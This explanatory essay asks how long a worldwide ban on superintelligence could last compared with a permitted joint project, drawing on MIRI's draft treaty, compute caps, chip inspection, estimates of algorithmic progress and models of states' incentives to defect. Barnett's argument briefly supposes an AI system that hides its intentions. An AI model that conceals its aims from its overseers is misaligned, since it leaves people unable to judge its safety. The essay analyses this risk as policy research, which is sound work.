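# How Long Could an AI Ban Last, Compared With a Permitted Joint Project?

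## The two arrangements, and what it means for one to last

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one, though several companies are trying, and the heads of some have publicly warned that the attempt could end in catastrophe. Most of the worry concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Engineers produce a modern AI system by running an automated training process that sets billions or trillions of numbers, not by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers how the system will act in circumstances unlike its training. On the "hard alignment" view, no foreseeable method will reliably solve the alignment problem.

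A government that takes that view seriously, or that fears what a rival would do with an obedient superintelligence, has a reason to want nobody to build one. States could ban the development of superintelligence everywhere, with no end date, or ban it everywhere except in a project or programme that they run or supervise together. Both would need inspectors and limits on what everyone else may do. They offer their members different prospects, so they may also differ in how long they would last.

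Any such agreement has to account for training compute and algorithmic progress. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. Governments have some control over compute because inspectors can count chips, but they have much less control over algorithmic progress.

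### A ban with no end date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, 2025) sets out an indefinite ban article by article. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose staff have long argued that alignment is very hard.

Their draft puts the United States and China in charge. By their estimate, if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while a joint halt that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. So the two powers form an Executive Council, which others may join later, and press as many countries as possible to sign. The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the proposals of the treaty's technical body, so neither power could loosen or tighten the limits alone. In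 an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. These rules are awkward because the treaty's numbers would need regular revision.

At the centre of the draft stands a set of compute caps, meaning legal ceilings on the training compute of any one model.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
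| Below 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report or approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; only methods from an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by the middle of that year. They would rather cap capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they cap training compute instead, with a margin for error.

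Inspectors would check compliance with the caps by monitoring chips. The draft measures hardware in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip common in AI data centres. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter, and states have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. The limit is sixteen because that many chips need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could cross the lower threshold but would find the upper one impractical to reach. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible while so few firms can make them; one Dutch company, ASML, builds all the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

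A cap on compute alone would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite measurements in which the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold every year, and a single invention can save more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. The draft therefore also forbids research that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training over many small sites. Verifying these research bans would depend on interviewing researchers, tracking who employs them and offering asylum to whistleblowers. This is more feasible than it may sound, because top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them, but it is still probably the weakest part of the design. Intelligence agencies can spot a large data centre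 from its power draw, but the drafters concede that a new approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

Much AI would stay legal. People could keep using models that predate the treaty, including versions of ChatGPT. Companies could build systems for particular jobs such as medical diagnosis or driving, and the technical body could exempt some of these even from the upper cap. Chip factories would keep running. Only members could own the larger clusters, which would give states a reason to join.

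That generosity rested on a judgement from August 2025 that merely running existing models could not do much to bring superintelligence closer. The judgement now looks outdated. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary in a libertarian magazine, cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It put the rate of improvement in Anthropic's models at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, mostly because of the use of AI in research and development. Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments must control the running of models as well as their training, and that this requires more invasive inspection. A treaty signed now would therefore have to be stricter than the one they drafted.

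Under the draft, violators would face sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on the offending data centres. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for any of this does not exist.

### Who wants a ban in 2026

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Although the bill is domestic legislation, it would make a worldwide ban the stated aim of American foreign policy, pursued through international agreements and export controls.

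Proposed bans draw the line in different places. The treaty draft uses the word superintelligence only for AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, also includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The bill also outlaws systems with any of six "precursor" traits. The first, Reason points out, is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors have said that today's models can automate research. On that reading, the bill would outlaw products already in use, and its supporters would have to take them away from people as soon as it took effect.

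The bill has not become law. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress that received it, and it lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since talked of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would target only AI that builds better AI, which he thinks might win some Republican votes. In early December Sanders was still pressing the Senate for a pause and a ban, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. President Trump opposes international control of AI. In the week the bill was unveiled, he told the United Nations General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control it and described AI as a race that America was winning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

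More than 70 British lawmakers from both houses of Parliament asked Andy Burnham to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The advocacy group ControlAI campaigns for an international treaty with the same aim. Its leader, Andrea Miotti, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The campaign continues, but it has not persuaded the White House or Downing Street.

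### Development under shared control

A sanctioned outlet is development that an agreement permits under shared control while forbidding it elsewhere. It can be a joint project, in which member states pool development in one organisation. The MAGIC proposal, for example, would give a single multinational laboratory the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI. It can also be licensed development, in which national companies continue under jointly agreed limits and mutual inspection. An American and a Chinese company might each train its own next model, up to a size both governments had approved, with the other country's inspectors on site.

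Scher and colleagues consider joint projects and licensing and reject both. They argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, including regulators and international bodies. If alignment is as hard as they believe, even a cautious project run by forty governments ends badly if it succeeds in building superintelligence. Someone who thinks patient, well-funded work could solve alignment will see the same project as the place to do that work. Much of the disagreement about which arrangement is *better* is therefore about how hard alignment is. Which one lasts longer is a partly separate question, because the wiser arrangement could be the one that ends sooner.

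The distinction between the two is also less sharp than their names suggest. The draft ban already contains exemptions for supervised work. Its drafters also list the creation of a globally monitored development project among the conditions on which they might lift it, so the ban could one day turn into a permitted joint project. The two arrangements differ in whether anyone may lawfully advance general-purpose AI.

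### What counts as lasting

An indefinite ban has no fixed end date, a permanent ban is meant to last forever, and a fixed-term ban lapses on a set day unless the parties renew it. People often confuse the three. The draft treaty is "of unlimited duration", yet its drafters want states to lift it once superintelligence can be built safely. Tens of thousands of people signed a public statement in late 2025 asking for a similar prohibition, to last until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. The Sanders–Casar bill combines a permanent prohibition on superintelligence with a temporary pause on AI at the level below it.

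The distinction affects who will sign. Some people who would welcome a halt of several decades would regard a permanent one as a disaster, because it might close off much of what science could achieve or require surveillance of every computer.

A treaty's stated duration is a poor guide to how long it lasts. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up a whole class of missiles, had unlimited duration from the start, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

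"Lasting" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the text stays in force, that the parties comply with it, or that the dangerous capability stays unbuilt. Lawyers can check whether the text is in force, and inspectors can check much of the compliance, but states would sign to keep the capability unbuilt. Durability therefore properly means how long an arrangement continues to prevent what it was made to prevent.

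A treaty can stay in force, with every member complying, and still fail to prevent superintelligence. Suppose, hypothetically, that forty states sign a treaty in 2028 that caps every training run at 10²⁴ FLOP but doesn't restrict research. All forty obey it, and inspectors find no violations for six years. Meanwhile, better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. By 2034, a legal training run can do what would have taken 729 times as much compute in 2028, or about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a run of that size could have produced superintelligence with 2028 methods, a company can now build it legally. An arrangement that permits a joint project could also fail without any violation, if the project itself built what its members feared.

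Prevention can also outlast the agreement itself. Scher and colleagues try to arrange this in their treaty. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. Afterwards, the remaining members may still use force to stop it. A government determined to leave probably would not help disarm itself first. Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

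### Four ways for it to end

A party can withdraw openly, with notice and a stated reason. It can breach the agreement in secret while remaining a member, for instance by training a model in an undeclared data centre. The agreement can lose force gradually, as algorithmic progress makes the caps less effective, exemptions multiply, or governments stop paying for inspectors. Or the parties can agree to terminate it, because it has served its purpose or because they prefer something else. The expiry of a fixed term counts as agreed termination because the parties chose the date when they signed. Replacement also counts, as when trading nations folded the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade into the World Trade Organization in the 1990s.

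One kind of ending can lead to another. The missile treaty went from an alleged breach to open withdrawal. Scher and colleagues foresee a similar sequence for AI, in which leaders who suspect a rival of running a covert project weigh the danger of that project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Suspicion alone could end a treaty that every party was obeying.

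How much the end of an arrangement matters depends on how much warning the other parties get. A breakout is a party's move, secret or open, to build what the agreement forbids. The response window is the time other parties have to detect a breakout and act before it becomes decisive. An open withdrawal with a year's notice may leave time for sanctions or a new bargain, but a hidden project discovered only when its system is finished leaves no time for either.

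### How long is long enough

How long an arrangement needs to last depends on what the time is for. If governments only want chips with built-in monitoring, so that inspectors need not be stationed in data centres, an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues suggests two to five years for development, plus time to deploy them. Preparing for mass unemployment, or for the concentration of power in whoever controls advanced AI, would take leaders years at least. Nobody knows how long solving alignment would take. The drafters think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short, and they advise preparing for one that lasts decades. If the strongest form of the hard-alignment view is correct, the ban has to last until somebody finds a kind of method that nobody can yet describe.

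On a more hopeful estimate, a short pause could suffice if AI systems do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because it relies on early systems being both capable enough to solve the problem and trustworthy enough to be put to work on it. They also argue for planning a long halt, since leaders can end it early if they later decide a shorter one will do.

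A convenient measure for comparing arrangements is the yearly failure rate, the chance that an agreement which has held so far stops preventing the dangerous capability within the next year. An agreed termination after the purpose has been met does not count as a failure. If the rate is the same every year, call it *p*, then the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Small differences in the rate grow into large ones:

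| Yearly failure rate | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 30 years | Years until failure is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 69 |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 35 |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 7 |

Solving the formula for the yearly failure rate shows how reliable an arrangement must be. For a nine-in-ten chance of lasting five years, the rate must be no higher than about 2 per cent. For the same chance of lasting thirty years, it must be no higher than about a third of 1 per cent. An agreement stable enough for installing better chips might therefore be far too unstable for solving alignment.

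A constant rate is probably a bad simplification. The pressure on members to leave may grow as the technology gets cheaper, or it may fade as habits form and the inspectorate gains experience. The direction of change can matter more than the starting point. If the annual failure rate starts at 1 per cent and rises by one point a year, the arrangement has a 57 per cent chance of surviving the first decade, compared with 90 per cent if the rate stays at 1 per cent. If the rate starts at 10 per cent but halves every year, the arrangement has about an 81 per cent chance of never failing.

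## Whether the temptation to leave a ban grows with time

The best reason to expect a ban's yearly failure rate to climb lies in what its members give up. These forgone benefits are the economic, medical and military gains that further AI development would have brought them. The argument has four steps:

1. A state that obeys a ban forgoes benefits.
2. The benefits grow, because the forbidden technology becomes more valuable or cheaper to build.
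3. A state stays in only while staying is worth more to it than leaving.
4. So support for the ban falls with time, until somebody leaves.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because a state also weighs the danger. If its fear grows as fast as the benefits, it has no more reason to leave in year thirty than in year one. The premises are roughly right, but each applies in fewer cases than it seems to.

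### What a member gives up

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted leaves existing models and specialised AI legal, so a member would lose only the difference between the AI it has and the AI it could have had, which might be modest at first. In the online discussion of *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay against pausing AI, one commenter predicted that if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, economic growth would still rise above 5 per cent a year as engineers adapted existing systems to robotics and other uses. Another participant was very sceptical, partly because most pause proposals restrict chips, which robot training also needs. If the first commenter is even partly right, members give up least in a ban's early years, while businesses are still finding uses for the AI they have, and more once those uses run out. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, which might outlaw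 products already in use, the early losses would be larger.

The essay bases its argument on simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labour makes economies grow ten or more times faster. People who want a pause often say they favour technology in general and make a single exception for AI. That exception becomes less believable as AI accounts for more of a country's growth. The essay compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880.

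But AI's share of growth will keep rising only if development continues. Under a ban that everyone obeyed, no country would be demonstrating what the others were missing, and ministers would have to rely on economists' estimates of the loss. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger says he thinks policymakers have trouble telling the promised benefits of AI from the hype around any other technology. That was truer in 2023 than it is today, when officials can try the products themselves. Heninger also expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically under a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. Forgone benefits would therefore grow fastest under a leaky ban, where research continues and someone occasionally demonstrates the results. Chips would probably keep getting cheaper either way, making cheating both easier and more rewarding.

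### The price of delay in lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the forgone benefits in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If *x* is the chance that it goes badly, launching now gives a higher life expectancy than never launching when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

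That startling threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the 40 remaining years only to 60, the same sum would give a threshold of 33 per cent. The choice between now and never is also artificial, so Bostrom goes on to let the risk fall while people wait. The best delay is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk today is 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula recommends waiting about nine years. If safety work removes half of it each year, about four years is enough. If it removes only a hundredth, the formula says to launch at once, because people would die waiting for an improvement that hardly comes. Only when the risk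 is extremely high and research makes almost no headway does the model recommend never launching. Someone who holds the hard-alignment view thinks the world is in that corner.

Deaths from illness and age run at a fairly steady rate, so on their own they would keep the pressure to lift a ban constant. But the amount of safety gained from another year of waiting could change. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first highly capable system exists, when researchers can test it directly, and to slow down as they solve the easier problems. Under an indefinite ban, they never get such a system to test. If they also exhaust what they can learn from older models, each further year adds less safety than the last while just as many people die, and a government that reasons this way will find the ban harder to defend in its twentieth year than in its second.

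Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong objections. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read it as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent. In the paper's forum discussion, one critic expected people to quote it loosely as a case for speed. The model counts only people already alive, so it puts no value on the future generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse that stance all things considered, and the paper recommends no particular policy. The narrow stance is still quite a realistic guide to the pressure on governments, because voters are living people and some of them are ill.

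### When leaving pays

No court can compel a great power to keep a treaty, so the treaty has to make compliance serve that power's interests. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) showed that the number of countries able to sustain full cooperation this way depends on the problem, and is sometimes fewer than three and sometimes 200 or more. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) set three tests for a climate treaty. It must attract members and make them comply, all while requiring them to change their behaviour a great deal. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, failed all three. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, but it could cancel out this penalty by demanding a generous new target as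 a condition of joining that period.

Barrett's example of a successful treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. At first 46 countries ratified it, and by 2009 every country had, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one they lost. By July 2007, rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into a common fund to cover poor countries' costs. Members also threatened to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and the threat was so effective that they never had to carry it out.

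Under the Montreal Protocol, the temptation to leave probably shrank with time, because a manufacturer that has rebuilt its factories around a substitute has little reason to go back. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect, although some economists have argued that governments would have done the same without it. The treaty may still be a poor model for anything else, and DeSombre, in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls the experience "remarkably particular".

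The specialised systems that the draft treaty allows would be the closest substitute for superintelligence under an AI ban. They could provide part of what it promises, especially in medicine. Bostrom's paper suggests that if people could expect age-related decline to drop by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence, they would lose less by waiting 50 years for it than they now lose by waiting ten. Members of a ban would therefore have good reason to invest heavily in medical AI. But medical systems would not help military planners who want an advantage over a rival, and the companies that build the largest general models might not be the ones to profit from them, whereas CFC makers could switch to selling substitutes much more easily.

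A state's gain from leaving also depends on how the others respond. If China left and the United States resumed development a month later, China would have only a month's lead in the race that followed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in compliance checks, argues that good verification makes an agreement more stable because a defector cannot build a large lead. It allows for an exception where even a brief violation could bring a decisive advantage. Superintelligence might be such a case, and a member would then be comparing the ban with the chance of winning outright.

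### Whether the fear fades

If every state obeys a ban for ten years and nothing terrible happens, that will be weak evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous. People who think it would be deadly and people who think it would be harmless both expect ten quiet years if nobody builds it. Better evidence would come from the AI that remains legal, for example if researchers learn to control it reliably or there is a serious accident with it. But supporters will say that the ban worked, opponents will say that there was never anything to fear, and voters may accept either claim on the strength of those ten years. Bostrom says a pause could backfire if it comes too early, strikes people as pointless and leaves them unwilling to pause again when it would help.

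Progress on safety could also weaken a ban. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. A partial solution to alignment might therefore tempt a government to leave, and the ban could end before the research it was meant to allow time for is complete.

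An example with invented numbers shows how these pressures combine. When the ban begins, in year 0, a state expects that being outside it would be worth 1 per cent of national income a year. That gain grows by 15 per cent a year. The state also believes that being outside the ban would add a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and it values a catastrophe as the loss of 25 years' national income. The perceived risk is therefore equivalent to losing 0.2 per cent of 25 years' income, or 5 per cent of one year's income, for every year outside. The gain starts at a fifth of this expected loss and overtakes it in year 12, when it reaches 5.35 per cent.

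| Change to the example | Year in which leaving first looks better |
|---|---|
| No change | 12 |
| Perceived risk falls by 5 per cent a year because nothing has gone wrong | 9 |
| Perceived risk rises by 10 per cent a year because tests of existing models keep turning up trouble | 37 |
| Other states impose sanctions that cost a leaver 3 per cent of its income every year | 15 |
| The gain grows by 5 per cent a year | 33 |
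| The gain stops growing at 4 per cent of income | Never |

In this example, very severe sanctions, worth 3 per cent of national income every year, extend the ban by three years, while slowing the growth of the gain from leaving extends it by 21. The example also assumes that the state stays until the gain from leaving exceeds the loss. A government that expected this to happen in year 12, and suspected that its rival had made the same calculation, might prefer to leave first, in year 10.

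### Bans that nobody could lift

Some opponents of a ban worry that it would last too long. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose restrictions on advanced AI that had no fixed end date and delayed its spread by more than ten years. He defined advanced AI as systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

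Barnett saw three ways for this to happen. Governments could pass a law, as many have against human cloning. They could extend a temporary halt, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became a complete phase-out. Or regulators could keep adding requirements until building anything became impractical, which is roughly what happened to American nuclear power.

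Barnett also gave reasons why a halt would be hard to lift. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, especially one that might hide its intentions, so a rule requiring proof could stand for decades. People who feared for their jobs might take over a ban that others had passed for safety. And if chips and methods kept improving during the halt, lifting it would release years of progress almost overnight. The longer the ban had lasted, the more dangerous ending it would look. If he is right about that, the fear of ending the ban grows along with the forgone benefits, so the temptation to leave may not grow.

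However, Barnett did not think the ban would sustain itself. He pointed out that governments cannot even eliminate tax havens, though the rewards of being one are tiny compared with those of advanced AI. He concluded that maintaining a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, which might do lasting harm to free institutions. For this reason, and because living people would lose the benefits of AI, he thought an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good. His two claims are consistent if a ban is politically hard to repeal but technically fragile, so that maintaining it takes more force each year.

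No government has imposed such a ban since then, so his forecast remains untested. The idea has moved from open letters to bills in the US Congress. Commentators at Fudan University in Shanghai described a 2026 report by Anthropic as a public call for a global pause in frontier development. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an online discussion, judged a pause or slowdown relatively likely. Barnett's opposition has become more personal. In later forum comments, he called speeding up AI morally acceptable, given adequate safety measures, because medical advances could come in time to save people alive now, including members of his family.

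Heninger wrote his essay partly in answer to Barnett, and he thinks the police state is unnecessary. In 1973 the American government expected nuclear power to supply more than half the country's electricity by 2000. Regulation made new plants uneconomic, nuclear's share levelled off at about 20 per cent, and ordinary life went on. Most of the worldwide pauses that AI Impacts examined had lasted about 50 years. Heninger thinks a pause can last longer than that only if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping, which police powers cannot do.

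Bostrom describes how a launch might be postponed endlessly. Whenever the date arrives, those in charge think "not today", like a swimmer at the edge of cold water. He considers this unlikely while several parties compete, and more worrying where an international body has broad discretion over timing. The Executive Council in the draft treaty is close to such a body, since each member can block any loosening. But a member can also leave with a year's notice, and a state that wanted slightly higher limits and could never get them might eventually do so. Rules that make a ban hard to amend may therefore lead to its collapse.

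### The record of restraint

History has more examples of technological restraint than most people would guess. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has listed about 160 possible cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology, though he says many need further analysis. He describes some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon meant to spread radioactive material. The American physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas thinks such lists are too short, because a weapon that never got past the design stage leaves little evidence and is easier to forget than one that exists.

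Some of his cases are weak. He attributes the decline of the early electric car to a taste for touring and the masculine image of petrol engines, but poor batteries seem a more likely cause. Others involve a single country, whose restraint did not stop anyone else. More generally, most of these technologies promised much less than AI does. For example, many states gave up germ weapons that their armed forces had never valued highly.

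AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* offers a partial answer by estimating the benefits people have passed up, which were evidently very large. Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, which can speed up vaccine trials, might have saved 100,000 to a million lives and trillions of dollars during the Covid-19 pandemic. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even experiments with this method.

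But most of these prizes would not have gone to the people deciding. An ethics board earns nothing from a faster vaccine. A large country would gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year from cooling the planet, but that is a small part of the worldwide benefit. Maas himself notes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing to sell along the way, and that AI is different. A reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* drew the same contrast between AI and nuclear power, saying that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. The company keeps the revenue, and its government gets the taxes and any military use.

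## How monitoring weakens as AI becomes cheaper to build

A government tempted to leave a ban could instead stay in and cheat. For now it would struggle to cheat on a large scale, because the most capable models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Inspectors under an AI treaty signed soon could count those chips, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. But each year, better methods let people train an equally capable model with fewer chips, so counting chips becomes less useful for detecting cheating.

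### What inspectors can check today

Only a few companies, chiefly Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design advanced AI chips, and a handful of factories in Taiwan, the United States and China make them. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that Washington and Beijing could control the supply of new chips by tightening existing rules. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which can use a whole power station's output. Governments could trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that proposed Plan A as an agreement between the United States and China, estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

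In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise inspectors to concentrate on following chips from the factory, because secret data centres may be hard to detect. In the simplest kind of inspection, inspectors visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. They also have to learn what the chips are doing. The operator could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample in a data centre that both sides trust. They would then add up the chip-hours, and the operator would pass if the unexplained remainder were too small to train a forbidden model.

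That last step works only while forbidden models take a lot of computing power to train. Suppose inspectors can account for 99 per cent of a data centre's work, and training a forbidden model would take 10 per cent of the centre's yearly capacity. The unexplained 1 per cent is too little to train one. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, that 1 per cent will be enough after about two years, even if inspectors still account for the rest. The chips that governments never found also become more useful. After about four years at the same pace, 1.5 per cent of the world's present chips could train anything that all of them together could train today.

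### How fast the need for chips falls

Scher and colleagues name three threats to their treaty: steady progress in methods, sudden jumps, and approaches other than deep learning. Today's leading models rely on deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

Scher and Thiergart assume that steady algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. To keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to extend monitoring each year to clusters a third of the size. If training a dangerous model in reasonable time takes 100,000 H100 chips today, sixteen would be enough after eight years. Scher and Thiergart also estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year, which together with the algorithmic progress cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost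 about $110,000 in five years. The draft's ban on work on better AI chips would prevent part of this fall in cost.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then fitted the equation

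capability = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta had used the same recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability came mostly from compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which means that the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

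The estimate is very rough. One Llama family alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, another gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold. That is arguably the better figure for judging a compute cap, since anyone working under a cap would choose the most efficient methods.

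MIRI, the treaty drafters' own institute, has published a much higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Its best guess is about twentyfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. A commenter objected that the result depends on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for poor methods, and inefficient models are easy to improve on. A yearly fall of threefold to ninefold looks more defensible.

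Evidence from inside a leading company also suggests that progress is fast. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. Outsiders had generally assumed that these models took more compute. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limits on it remain worth having.

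### When a cap fails

These rates make it possible to estimate how long a compute cap can work without revision. Let *D* be the training compute that a dangerous model would need today, *C* the cap, and *g* the factor by which methods improve each year. After *t* years the dangerous model needs only *D*/*g*ᵗ. The cap fails when that amount has fallen to *C*, at which point *g*ᵗ = *D*/*C*. Taking logarithms gives

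*t* = ln(*D*/*C*) / ln *g*

Nobody knows *D* for superintelligence, so any value is illustrative. If a dangerous model needs 1,000 times the compute the cap allows, the cap fails after 6.3 years when methods improve threefold a year, and after 3.9 years when they improve sixfold.

| Yearly gain in methods (*g*) | Cap fails if *D*/*C* = 100 | Cap fails if *D*/*C* = 1,000 | Cap fails if *D*/*C* = 10,000 |
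|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11 years | 17 years | 23 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 9 times | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 4.2 years |

Making the cap much stricter adds surprisingly little time, far less than slowing the research that improves AI methods. Cutting the cap to a tenth adds about two years when methods improve threefold a year, and a little over one year when they improve sixfold.

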